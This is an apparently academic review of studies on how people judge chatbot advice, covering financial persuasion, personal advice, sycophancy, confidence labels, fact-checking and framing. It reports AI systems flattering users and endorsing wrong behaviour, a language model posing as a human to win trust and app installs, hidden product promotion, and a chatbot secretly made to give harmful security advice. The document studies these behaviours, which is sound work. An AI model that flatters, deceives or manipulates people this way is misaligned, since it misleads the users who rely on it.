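The way the chatbot argued may have influenced investors more than the bank's motive did. Greubel and colleagues had a language model rate how persuasive each adviser sounded, without telling it which advisers were human. The chatbots averaged 6.22 out of 9 and the humans 4.73. Adjusting for these ratings reduced the chatbots' advantage in steering people from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2. The type of argument explained much less of the advantage, since humans and chatbots both mostly talked about fees. But the overall rating combines clarity, confidence and reasoning, so it does not show which of them mattered.

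*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that an appealing manner can hide poor advice. In the study, 64 people received the profile of an imaginary investor, such as a cautious one who wanted regular dividends. They discussed several shares with a chatbot and rated how well each suited that investor. The researchers then compared their rankings with a financial expert's. Some participants tried two versions of the chatbot, one extroverted and agreeable, the other conscientious and more reserved. They were more satisfied with the extroverted one, although it gave worse advice.

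No one had told that chatbot to mislead anybody, so looking for hidden motives would not have helped. The study was small, and people might be more attentive with their own savings. In the Bayreuth experiment, participants were somewhat more satisfied after good advice, but the same chatbot gave both the good and the bad advice, in the same manner. People may be able to sense a difference in quality when the manner is constant but miss it when the worse adviser is more pleasant.

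In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) tested the style of financial advice separately from its stated source. They wrote the same recommendation in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community, and showed it with a correct source label, an incorrect one or none. The 285 American participants judged eight decisions about matters such as credit card debt and emergency savings. They rated the planner's style 0.33 standard deviations higher than the AI style for clarity, reasoning and fit, and were less worried that it was harmful or misleading (by 0.25). A planner's label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable (by 0.23). An AI label had no significant effect on any of these judgements. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) adds that differences between styles were most visible under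 an AI label, which may have made people read more closely.

Higher stakes made participants in Kapadia and colleagues' study 0.44 standard deviations more worried about harmful or misleading advice. This fits the idea that people are warier when a mistake would have worse consequences. But the researchers had checked the recommendations, so the study could not show whether the extra worry would have helped anyone catch a bad one.

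Manner seems to have influenced people more than a label of competence did, and a general warning about motive influenced them least. But people did take motive into account in Oktar and colleagues' experiments, where they rated a credit card lower when they knew how much the person recommending it would earn. The Bayreuth investors knew only that the bank had some interest in their choice, and had to work out what that implied about a clear, confident recommendation. A company with something to sell can easily make its chatbot talk like a financial planner, but it has little reason to disclose how much commission it earns.

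## Casual and personal conversation

Maynard expects people to be least vigilant in casual conversation, and truth-default theory suggests the same. But casual conversation includes small talk about hobbies, advice on a personal problem, and friendly exchanges that lead up to a request. In each case, someone may accept a claim because she is less vigilant or because there is little to check.

A person may question little in a chat because she has lowered her guard or because there is little to check. In the first case, she accepts a claim that she would have doubted in an advertisement or a consultation. In the second, she would have accepted it anywhere, because a mistake would do almost no harm or because no check would reveal it (L or d is small in the earlier rule for deciding what to check). A chatbot's tip about which tomatoes to plant is probably of the second kind. The distinction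 matters when a chat includes a claim that could do serious harm if wrong, such as a remark that a capsule can replace blood pressure tablets. Only someone who has lowered her guard would be more likely to believe it in a chat than elsewhere.

### Advice about hobbies and advice about problems

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) compared small talk with personal advice. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. They recruited 2,302 people, representative of the UK population, to talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants first chose a subject from health, careers and relationships, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups. In eight groups, the chatbot gave advice on the chosen subject, and in the ninth it chatted about the participant's hobbies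 and interests. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers told them to treat its advice with caution.

Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned for a second session. In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group (an odds ratio of about 2.1).

The hobby group is the best evidence here on small talk. The researchers had not asked that chatbot to give advice, but it still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and more than half of the participants reported acting on them. So small talk with a chatbot can contain claims that people act on. People lose little by trying most hobby suggestions, however, so acting on them doesn't show that they had lowered their guard. The lower figure doesn't show that people were more careful about hobbies either, because the hobby chatbot offered less advice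 and its users had not come with a problem to solve.

Participants who discussed health were more likely to follow the advice (73.0%) than those who discussed relationships (70.5%) or careers (64.8%). (All three figures are below the overall 75.6%, presumably because the researchers calculated them on a different base.) This ranking is the opposite of what we might expect if people were especially wary of medical claims. But participants chose their own subject, and health advice, such as going for more walks, may be easier to follow than career advice, such as asking for a promotion.

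The researchers varied three features of the advice, but only personalisation affected how many people followed it. When the chatbot had participants' personal details and answers to earlier questions, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. The details may have helped it give more suitable advice, or people may have trusted a chatbot more when it seemed to know them, but the trial can't distinguish between these explanations. Experienced chatbot users were also somewhat more likely to follow the advice. That doesn't fit well with the idea that people become warier as they see chatbots fail, unless those who noticed failures had stopped using them.

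### Whether people were more careful when more was at stake

Language models rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the suggested action in each conversation was. Participants followed more than 60% of the advice even when these stakes were high or very high, and the rate did not differ reliably between high and low stakes. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people did not adjust their reliance on the chatbot to the possible consequences.

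This is weak evidence against the view that people scrutinise claims more when a mistake would do more harm. The estimated effect of higher stakes on following the advice was slightly negative (−0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.01), so the trial may have missed a small effect. The researchers also did not assign the stakes at random. Someone with a serious problem has more reason to check the advice, but also more reason to do something about the problem, and these could cancel out. People with moderately serious problems were the most likely to follow the advice, and those with very serious ones were the least likely, though 62% of them still did.

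A bigger difficulty is that almost all of the advice was sound. A separate model screened every reply and had GPT-4o rewrite any that looked harmful. When the researchers reviewed the flagged replies, they judged that 0.09% of the chatbot's messages might have contained harmful advice. Without the screening, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen such a message. The trial therefore measured how often people act on good advice. Because there was no bad advice for comparison, a high rate of following the advice doesn't show that participants weren't vigilant enough.

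Some results suggest that people did assess what they heard. Those who said straight after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to report later that they had. Participants also followed advice more often when they found it surprising. By contrast, readers in Landrum and colleagues' experiment found surprising medical advice less credible. That advice contradicted what most people believe, whereas a surprising career suggestion may just be one the person had not thought of.

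*Tailored to you* (2026) describes more direct evidence from an experiment by Landes and co-authors, who varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the advice when the justification was bad, so they must have been paying attention to the reasons, even on a personal matter where they could not look up the answer. A bad reason that sounded plausible might still have persuaded them.

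People are unlikely to learn which personal advice to trust by noticing how they feel afterwards. Well-being was slightly lower immediately after a conversation about a personal problem than after one about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the second session. Participants who had followed the advice rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better than those who had not, but the gap was the same in the hobby group. Feeling better after acting on a chatbot's advice about a marriage is therefore little evidence that the advice was good.

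All these results rely on participants' own reports of what they did. Some may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers wanted that answer, or because they would have done the same thing anyway.

### Agreement that seems objective

In an exploratory analysis of the same trial, people were more likely to follow a chatbot's advice when it flattered them, but a broader measure of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users too much, made no difference. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common sycophancy is and then tested its effects experimentally. They gave general requests for advice to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Among replies that took a clear side, about 87% of the models' replies endorsed the user's behaviour, compared with 39% of people's.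 The models also sided with the user in 51% of disputes in which members of a Reddit forum had judged that person to be in the wrong.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of these disputes, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of the behaviour. In one dispute, a man had announced his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that approved or disapproved over eight exchanges. Ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7, and the table shows the average after approval minus the average after disapproval.

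| | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Approval also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault in messages to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received approval, 50% did so, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

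The effect was smallest when people discussed their own conflicts. This fits the idea that people judge claims better when they know more about the subject, since these participants had been present at the conflict, unlike the chatbot. But they had also had much longer to make up their minds, which could explain the smaller effect.

The approving chatbot may not have misled people about their own conflicts. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), includes the instructions for both chatbots. The disapproving one had to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. The researchers had chosen ambiguous situations, so part of the difference between the chatbots' effects could come from unfair criticism. The imagined disputes are better evidence of error, because the approving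 reply in those cases disagreed with most people who had considered them.

Participants often described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the earlier version, they used such words about equally often for both chatbots, so agreement did not make the chatbot seem more objective, but it did not make people suspicious either. In the experiment with human and AI labels, approval had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. The researchers measured this impression but did not vary it, so these people may have differed from the others in some other way.

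Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a sharper contrast when people discussed politics. Their 3,285 participants saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. They were vigilant about the source mainly when it disagreed with them. That is partly reasonable, because someone confident of her view has grounds to doubt a speaker who contradicts it. But it is a mistake for her to treat a chatbot's approval as evidence that she is right if it would have approved regardless.

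When Cheng and colleagues labelled a reply as coming from an AI, people trusted it less and thought it was of lower quality than the same reply labelled as human. But the label made no significant difference to how much the reply's approval changed their view of the dispute.

People can also be misled by agreement while paying full attention, even when the examples they see are true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a biased choice of what evidence to show. Participants tried to discover a hidden rule, which was that all the numbers were even. An ordinary chatbot behaved no differently from one instructed to provide examples that confirmed the participant's guess. When participants saw random even numbers instead, 29.5% found the rule, nearly five times the share with the ordinary chatbot.

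Someone who describes a quarrel to a chatbot is in a similar position. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Such a reply fits what the user remembers, so content vigilance gives her no reason to doubt it. She could check it by asking the friend she quarrelled with, but that would be awkward. If the chatbot's agreement has already made her as confident as she wanted to be, the heuristic-systematic model implies that she will look no further.

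However, users may not take all agreement at face value. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants who leaned in opposite directions on a decision talked to a measurably sycophantic chatbot. Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs about what other people would choose were slightly closer together (by 0.11 standard deviations). The participants seem to have learned something about how others saw the matter, although the chatbot tended to support their own side.

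### When a friendly exchange leads to a request

Harmless small talk can still put people at risk if the trust it creates carries over to a later request. Romance scams depend on this. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied a type in which criminals spend weeks or months befriending someone online, then steer them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, most of them low-level workers who had been trafficked. In one division of about 300 people, 87% worked on making contact and building trust.

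To find out whether a language model could build this kind of trust, the researchers asked 22 volunteers to text two strangers every day for a week. One was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was a language model posing as a person. Volunteers believed that both were human and that the study was about how people form relationships online. The conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) did so for the model, compared with about four (18%) for the human.

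Volunteers also reported more trust in the model overall. The difference was clearest for emotional trust and how connected they felt, but was not statistically significant for how reliable they found the two partners. One volunteer called the model "a very good listener". Many volunteers may have installed the app because they liked their partner, without forming a view on whether the partner knew about apps.

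Trust built through small talk may have made the volunteers more willing to agree to the request, but the results do not establish this. Every volunteer had chatted for a week before the request, so nobody knows how many would have installed the app for a complete stranger. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the model recommended a productivity app, which some volunteers may have found more useful. A request to install something may also seem safer in a university study than in a message from a stranger. Since the volunteers thought the model was a person, the experiment does not show how they would have treated the same request from a chatbot they knew was AI.

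Some volunteers briefly suspected that the model was not human, usually because it seemed to know about so many things. Maynard expects fluent knowledge to make people less vigilant, but here it made these volunteers more vigilant. A wide range of knowledge can be out of place when strangers are chatting about their day.

The interviews suggest that victims of real scams are not a fair sample of how people respond to friendliness. Scammers drop people who keep expressing doubts or seldom reply, so those who lose money were probably less sceptical than average from the start. Some victims may have been vigilant and still lost money, because the fake platforms often let them withdraw small early gains, which would reassure even a fairly careful investor. In the earlier rule, this reduces d, the chance that a check would reveal the fraud.

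### Advertisements inside ordinary replies

A chatbot can also promote a product during a conversation about something else. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, readers chose from a catalogue, and most missed a chatbot's undisclosed promotion of books. Shoppers may expect a recommendation to be partly a sales pitch, so people who ask for help with something else might be even less likely to look for one.

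*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested advertisements in a chatbot's replies to everyday requests, such as help with a cover letter. The researchers labelled the advertisements for 60 of the participants, using a design based on Google's sponsored search results. Of these 60, 27 noticed the label, another four clicked on it, and the remaining 29, nearly half, missed it. Noticing a label is easier than detecting an undisclosed bias, so this result is not directly comparable with that of the book experiment.

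Some participants who noticed the advertising were quite vigilant. Roughly 18 asked the chatbot about it, often to demand a reply without it, and one complained that the chatbot had tried to mislead them with a "technically true thing". People writing a cover letter are presumably judging whether the letter is good, and so pay little attention to a product mentioned along the way. For some, a single noticeable advertisement was enough to make them wary.

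### The same claim in two settings

None of these experiments put the same claim to people in both a casual and a formal setting. Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss a problem or a hobby, so the advice changed along with the setting. Cheng and colleagues came closer in their first experiment, which gave people the same verdict on a dispute in either a warm, informal style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. But everyone in that experiment was asked to consider a dispute, so even the informal version was not casual conversation. On this evidence, the idea that people are less vigilant in casual conversation is an inference from theories of communication rather than an experimental finding.

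Researchers could test this by having a chatbot mention the blood pressure capsule to some people while chatting about a relative's holiday, and to others during a health consultation. The chatbot would also need to make some true claims about other treatments. Asking participants whether each claim was true would make the conversation less casual, so researchers could instead ask them a day later to advise a friend with high blood pressure, and check separately which claims they remembered.

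If people who remembered the claims passed on more of both the true and the false ones after the chat than after the consultation, casual talk would have made them more willing to believe what they heard. If they passed on the same share of each in both settings, they would have been just as vigilant in the chat, and people would seem credulous in small talk only because most of what they hear there is harmless.

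## Warnings, confidence labels and the decision to check

Developers can add a disclaimer to a chatbot's answers, or a label that shows how confident the model is. These notices might help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, or they might only make readers accept fewer answers of both kinds. Two experiments from 2026 tested such notices across several topics. Their results for medicine seem to conflict, since people trusted medical answers most in one experiment and least in the other.

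### Two rankings of medical advice

In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short paragraphs of general guidance about finance, AI, or medicine and wellness. About three quarters of the ratings were for paragraphs with a disclaimer, such as "This is general information, not medical advice." On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 4.15 for medicine, 3.85 for finance and 3.84 for AI. The AI figure is weak evidence about trust in machine-written advice, because GPT-4 had drafted the paragraphs on all three subjects and the disclaimer on the AI ones described them as information "about AI systems".

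In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American chatbot users one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some participants saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Participants trusted the medical answers less than the gardening answers (by 0.25 standard deviations) and the mathematical ones (by 0.15).

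| | Todkar | Warren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 52, mostly with a master's degree | 5,151, similar to US adults in age, education and race |
| Material | A paragraph of general guidance | A chatbot's answer to a specific question |
| Subjects compared with medicine | Finance and AI | Gardening and mathematics |
| Accuracy | No deliberate errors described | Correct or wrong at random |
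| Participants rated their trust in | The information in the paragraph | The chatbot's responses |

The two results are compatible, because medicine is the only subject they share. Both experiments would have come out as they did if people trusted advice on gardening and mathematics most, medical advice less and financial advice least. That order would also fit with people being wary of financial advice because they expect somebody to be earning a commission. But nobody has tested all these subjects together, and other differences between the experiments could have produced the reversal.

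Participants may have trusted the medical answer less because it was so specific. Most people are familiar with general wellness advice, but few know the right dose of labetalol, and a mistake about it could be dangerous. Both versions of the medical answer also ended by telling the reader to consult a healthcare professional, while the gardening answer ended with "That's it!" The medical answer therefore contained a warning even when the researchers had added no label, and participants who trusted it less may have been taking that warning seriously.

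The visible chatbot may also have contributed to the reversal. Reis and colleagues found that people trust medical advice less when they think an AI wrote it, and Todkar's readers could have imagined that the medical paragraphs came from a health leaflet. This would explain the reversal only if believing that an AI wrote the advice reduces trust more for medicine than for gardening, which neither experiment tested. Todkar's ranking is also the less certain of the two, because it is based on only eight paragraphs per subject and a few well-written medical ones could have raised the average.

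The wrong answers do little to explain the low ratings of medicine. Among the roughly 4,100 participants who saw some indication of confidence, Warren and colleagues found no significant interaction between the subject and whether the answer was correct. Participants were more sceptical about medicine than about the other subjects, by about the same amount whether the dose was correct or wrong. There was no sign that they were better at spotting the medical error than the others. However, each subject had only one question, so the result may not hold for medical advice in general.

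### What the notices changed

Todkar asked participants to rate how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion. The average rating was 3.40 out of 5 for a bold disclaimer below the text, 3.26 for a banner above it and 3.23 for small print. These differences were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences from the 3.12 average for paragraphs with no disclaimer. Because participants gave that rating when there was no disclaimer, the ratings can't have measured only the influence of disclaimers.

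Todkar suggests that a disclaimer can increase trust because readers take it as a sign of honesty. One participant said the information was more convincing because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. But the paper does not compare trust in paragraphs with and without a disclaimer, so the suggestion rests on remarks like this one.

Warren and colleagues provide better evidence. Some of their participants saw a high or low confidence rating below the answer, as a label, a speech bubble or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others saw source icons with a sentence saying, for example, that plant experts agreed or that few sources gave the same instructions. The researchers assigned the stated confidence at random. Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. They also rated correct answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62, so stated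 confidence affected accuracy ratings as much as whether the answer was correct.

In the paper's statistical results, the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics. This does not clearly support the claim in its discussion that confidence indicators appeared less effective for medical answers. The effect of the indicator's design did vary by topic on two other measures: how far participants felt they had enough information to evaluate the answer, and how much their overall impression of the chatbot changed once they learned whether its answer was right.

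People also disagree about what a confidence label means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users aged 16 to 29. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean how much of the answer was right, or how faithful the answer was to a source. One participant thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified its answer, so she wouldn't need to check it herself.

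### Who checks

People say that they check more when more is at stake. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verified answers at least sometimes, and 39% said one reason was that the subject was important. The share who considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure was 79% for health, 72% for financial planning, 59% for everyday questions and 58% for relationships. This roughly matches Maynard's ordering, but the figures measure what people want to know rather than what they do. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of users' experiences with false answers, one participant reported trusting a chatbot completely when "it's ok to be wrong" and only 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct.

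In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne recorded whether people actually checked a chatbot's answers. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. Each question appeared with the chatbot's answer, which was correct for three questions and wrong for three. A button opened a web search, and participants could also question the chatbot or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

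On each question, about 55% of participants visited at least one website that was not an AI tool. But only 54 people checked some answers this way and not others, while 82 did so on all six questions and 63 on none. People were as likely to check a correct answer as a wrong one, but somewhat more likely to check when they thought the question was hard for the chatbot.

The researchers' statistical model gives an idea of how much depended on the person. It estimates how much the tendency to check varied between participants (a variance of 28.5) and between questions (0). Models of yes-or-no outcomes conventionally assign a variance of 3.29 to chance. The share of the unexplained variation that lay between people was therefore

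28.5 / (28.5 + 0 + 3.29) ≈ 0.90

or about 90%.

Participants described their checking as much more selective. In answer to an open question, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong, but about half that number visited ordinary websites for some questions and not others. Some participants may have used other AI tools selectively, but the gap is a reason to be careful with surveys in which people say they check when it matters.

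Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other websites. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude people already had, and conclude that it drives the decision to check. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so checking could have lowered their trust, rather than low trust leading them to check. Someone who had looked up every answer and found three of them wrong would have had good reason to give chatbots a low rating.

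If checking is largely a personal habit, some apparent differences between domains may come from who asks about them. Suppose that 60% of people who ask chatbots about health always check the answers, compared with 40% of those who ask about money, and that the rest never check. People would then check health answers 20 percentage points more often, even if no individual treated the two topics differently. This could affect comparisons like the one in Luettgau and colleagues' trial, where participants chose their own topic. It cannot explain the low trust in medical answers that Warren and colleagues found, because they assigned topics at random.

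The experiment leaves open whether the subject of a claim affects how readily people check it, because all six questions were general knowledge and participants stood to gain 10p on each. People might look up the dose of a drug even if they never look up a fact about elephants.

### Checking, warmth and knowledge

Visiting more websites did not make participants more accurate. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which sources conflict, and for the chatbot's wrong answer they used the most common misleading one in the search results. For example, many pages say elephants were the first non-primates to pass the mirror test, although bottlenose dolphins passed it five years earlier. A check was therefore unlikely to reveal the error, so d was low in the earlier rule for deciding what to check. The result may not apply to questions on which most sources agree. But the problem extends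 beyond trivia. In five experiments by Aslett and co-authors, which Yazan and colleagues cite, searching online made people more likely to believe false or misleading news.

Half of the participants saw a warm version of the chatbot, which gave the same answers but added emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked. It roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with a wrong answer, which the researchers present as their most consequential finding about warmth. The odds of agreeing with a correct answer rose by almost as much (1.9 times), although this fell just short of statistical significance. The simplest reading is that friendliness made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Even this is uncertain, because the effect on agreement was not significant when the researchers analysed all the answers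 together.

The researchers' separate results for correct and wrong answers show which characteristics were associated with better discernment. For each characteristic, the table gives the odds ratio of choosing the correct option for someone who scored one standard deviation higher.

| | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 1.7 | 0.69 |
| Feeling familiar with the topic | 1.4 | 0.64 |
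| Thinking the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.21 | 2.5 |
| Knowledge of AI terms | 0.86 (not significant) | 1.5 |

Trust helped people when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and doubts about its ability had the opposite effect. Both mainly change how many answers a person accepts. Only people who knew more about terms such as "token" and "hallucination" did better when the chatbot was wrong without doing clearly worse when it was right. They rated this knowledge themselves, and they may have differed from other participants in other ways, such as general education.

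Feeling familiar with a topic made people more likely to accept a wrong answer about it. Participants rated their familiarity at only about 2 out of 7 on average, so probably few of them knew enough to notice a wrong answer. The finding may therefore be consistent with the idea that knowledge helps people catch errors.

### Bad advice that sounded reasonable

A small experiment on computer security illustrates how much a listener's existing beliefs matter. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to set up a laptop for working from home. A chatbot advised them on passwords, the firewall, antivirus software, encryption and the screen lock. For the last two tasks, which varied between participants, the researchers secretly replaced the chatbot with a version trained to give harmful advice. Participants had no internet access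 and believed they were testing a new product.

When the altered chatbot advised six people to disable or greatly delay the screen lock, five distrusted it. Four of the five people it advised against encrypting the drive also distrusted it. But four of six trusted it when it recommended running several antivirus programs at once, although only one should run at a time. Most people can see why an unlocked screen is a risk, but several layers of protection sound sensible, and one participant called the idea "a smart move". Those who rejected the antivirus advice mostly did so because of something they already knew or believed about the software, or because they distrusted chatbots in general.

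*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a similar pattern when people read a model's reasoning step by step. Participants who agreed with the model's judgement were less likely to notice errors in the reasoning, and those who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as if there had been none. People can also set aside what they already know. When the chatbot recommended passwords of three or four characters and explained that modern practice no longer required long ones, two of five people trusted the advice, perhaps because the explanation gave them a reason to think their knowledge was out of date.

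Participants also tended to trust the chatbot more when it correctly described where to find a Windows setting, even if changing that setting was a bad idea. One person's trust rose from 2 to 3 out of 5 after the chatbot advised disabling the screen lock, apparently because its directions to the setting were accurate. People can easily check directions by following them, but accurate directions are little evidence that the advice is sound.

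Distrust did not always stop participants from following bad advice. Lit and colleagues report that participants followed it in 16 of 30 tasks, although another count in the paper implies at least 20. One participant had "little confidence" in the firewall instructions but followed them anyway, having no experience of firewalls. Participants had no internet access, so they could not verify anything, and the task descriptions told them to act on the chatbot's advice. The trust figures also partly reflect behaviour, because the researchers used participants' actions to decide whether to count middling ratings as trust.

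### When a warning improves discernment

A notice can make readers more discerning if it appears more often on wrong answers than on correct ones. A standard disclaimer cannot do this, because it appears on every answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, an experiment with 500 people, compared a standard disclaimer with a fuller explanation of the risks of using language models. The explanation reduced trust, especially when it focused on health, but people felt no more confident about deciding when to rely on an answer. People who understood language models less had trusted them more, and the explanation narrowed this gap. That would be useful if they had been trusting too much, but it would not help them identify a particular wrong answer.

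A confidence label can differ from one answer to the next, so its value depends on how often it is right. The results from Warren and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Let q be the share of answers with the appropriate label, meaning high confidence on a correct answer and low confidence on a wrong one. The gap between people's accuracy ratings of correct and wrong answers would then be about

gap = 0.155 + 0.15 × (2q − 1)

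Here 0.155 is the gap that participants showed with random labels, and 0.15 is the effect of a high rather than a low label. The formula assumes that the two effects add up, which fits the absence of a significant interaction between them. With q = 0.5 the labels are uninformative and the gap stays at 0.155. If 80% of labels were right, the gap would rise to 0.245, and if all were right, to 0.305. If every label were wrong, it would almost disappear. Accurate labels would therefore make readers more discerning, but the improvement would be small on a five-point scale. A developer who labelled every answer "high confidence" would raise trust without improving discernment.

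Reliable evidence about whether the answer was right had a far larger effect. Before participants learned this, they trusted the chatbot only 0.08 standard deviations more when it was right than when it was wrong. After the researchers told them, the gap was 1.94, and the labels no longer had a significant effect. Outside an experiment, nobody tells people the right answer in this way, but a warning that led them to a good source could have some of the same effect. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and co-authors in which people who verified a chatbot's sources were better at judging when to rely on it, though they still accepted some wrong answers. By contrast, when Bo and co-authors highlighted the uncertain parts of a model's output, people relied less on its wrong answers but also rejected more of its correct ones.

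Feedback on earlier answers can also help people judge a chatbot, though slowly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed science questions with an assistant and could learn the true answers. They adjusted their trust to some extent, but an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded them 61% of the time. Those who recognised that it was unreliable were unsure whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. A warning that AI can make mistakes mentions only the first possibility, so it gives users little reason to suspect a chatbot like the one in the security experiment.

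## Accurate facts and slanted framing

Someone who takes a warning seriously and checks every fact in a chatbot's answer can still be misled if the answer is accurate but leaves out important facts. People may be less watchful for slanted framing than for false facts, because looking up a claim is easier than working out what is missing. Several experiments fit this idea, but none settles it, partly because people often miss false facts too.

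### One tablet described five ways

Suppose a trial compares a new blood pressure tablet with an older one over five years. Of every 100 patients on the new tablet, 4 have a stroke and 12 have fainting spells. Of every 100 on the older tablet, 6 have a stroke and 3 have fainting spells. The company that makes the new tablet could have its chatbot mislead patients in any of these ways:

| Method | What the patient reads | What is misleading |
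|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Only 1 in 100 patients has a stroke." | The trial found 4 in 100. |
| Selective omission | "Strokes fell from 6 in 100 patients to 4." | The fainting is missing. |
| Emphasis | Three paragraphs about strokes, then a last line giving both fainting rates | The fainting looks like a detail. |
| Equivalent wording | "88 in 100 patients never faint." | This sounds safer than "12 in 100 faint". |
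| Presupposition | "Many doctors have yet to realise that the new tablet is better." | The sentence takes for granted that it is better. |

A fact-check compares statements with the evidence, so it catches false statements but can miss slant in an answer whose sentences are all true. An answer about a tablet that can cause fainting might omit that risk, describe it in reassuring words, or mention it only briefly at the end, and still pass. A fact-check can also miss an assumption. The sentence "Most doctors don't realise this tablet is better" makes a claim about doctors while assuming that the tablet is better. Someone who objects that most doctors do realise it disputes the claim but accepts the assumption. A careful checker could examine the assumption, but would have to notice it first. Even then, the evidence alone may not settle whether the tablet is better, because that also depends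 on how much a patient minds fainting.

Readers have the same difficulty. Content vigilance mainly catches claims that contradict what a person already knows, and a true sentence about strokes contradicts nothing the patient knows. She will not notice that fainting was left out unless she has already heard of it or thinks to ask about side effects. Distrust of the company might prompt her to ask, so source vigilance may be more useful.

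Mistakes in framing are also harder to identify than a wrong number such as 1 in 100, because every description leaves something out and anyone reporting the fainting has to choose which number to give first. A reasonable test is whether the patient would decide differently after hearing the rest, but the answer may vary from patient to patient.

### Survival rates and death rates

Equivalent wording is the easiest of these methods to study, because both versions contain the same information. The best-known experiment, which *Flipping Patients and Frames* describes as a classic, comes from *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), by Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker, Harold Sox and Amos Tversky. Patients and Harvard physicians chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of 100 people who had surgery, 90 lived through the treatment, 68 were alive after a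 year and 34 after five years. The figures for radiation were 100, 77 and 22. Surgery therefore offered a better chance of long-term survival but carried a risk of dying during treatment.

Some participants read those figures. Others read the numbers of deaths, which were 10, 32 and 66 with surgery and 0, 23 and 78 with radiation.

| | Chose radiation after reading survival figures | Chose radiation after reading death figures |
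|---|---|---|
| Patients | 22% | 40% |
| Physicians | 16% | 50% |

The wording changed the physicians' choices by 34 percentage points and the patients' by 18. The groups were too small to show that physicians were more susceptible, but there is no sign that they were less so.

Medical knowledge can help physicians spot a false figure. Most physicians would find it odd to read that nobody dies during lung surgery, but "90 of 100 live" is correct. To resist the wording, they only had to notice that 10 of the 100 die, which takes no medical training. Expertise may therefore protect less against framing than against false figures, though the experiment did not test this because it included no false figures. Expertise does not reliably protect against factual errors either, since a language model's wrong answers sometimes led physicians to abandon their own correct ones.

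Paying close attention to the figures may not protect people from slanted framing. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, includes a study in which some people chose between surgery and radiation mainly from the data and others from personal experience. Among those who used the data, survival wording made surgery significantly more popular. The obvious remedy is to give both survival and death rates. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both rates, or only survival rates, were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only death rates. If both together are the fairest description, death rates alone distorted choices more than survival rates alone in that study.

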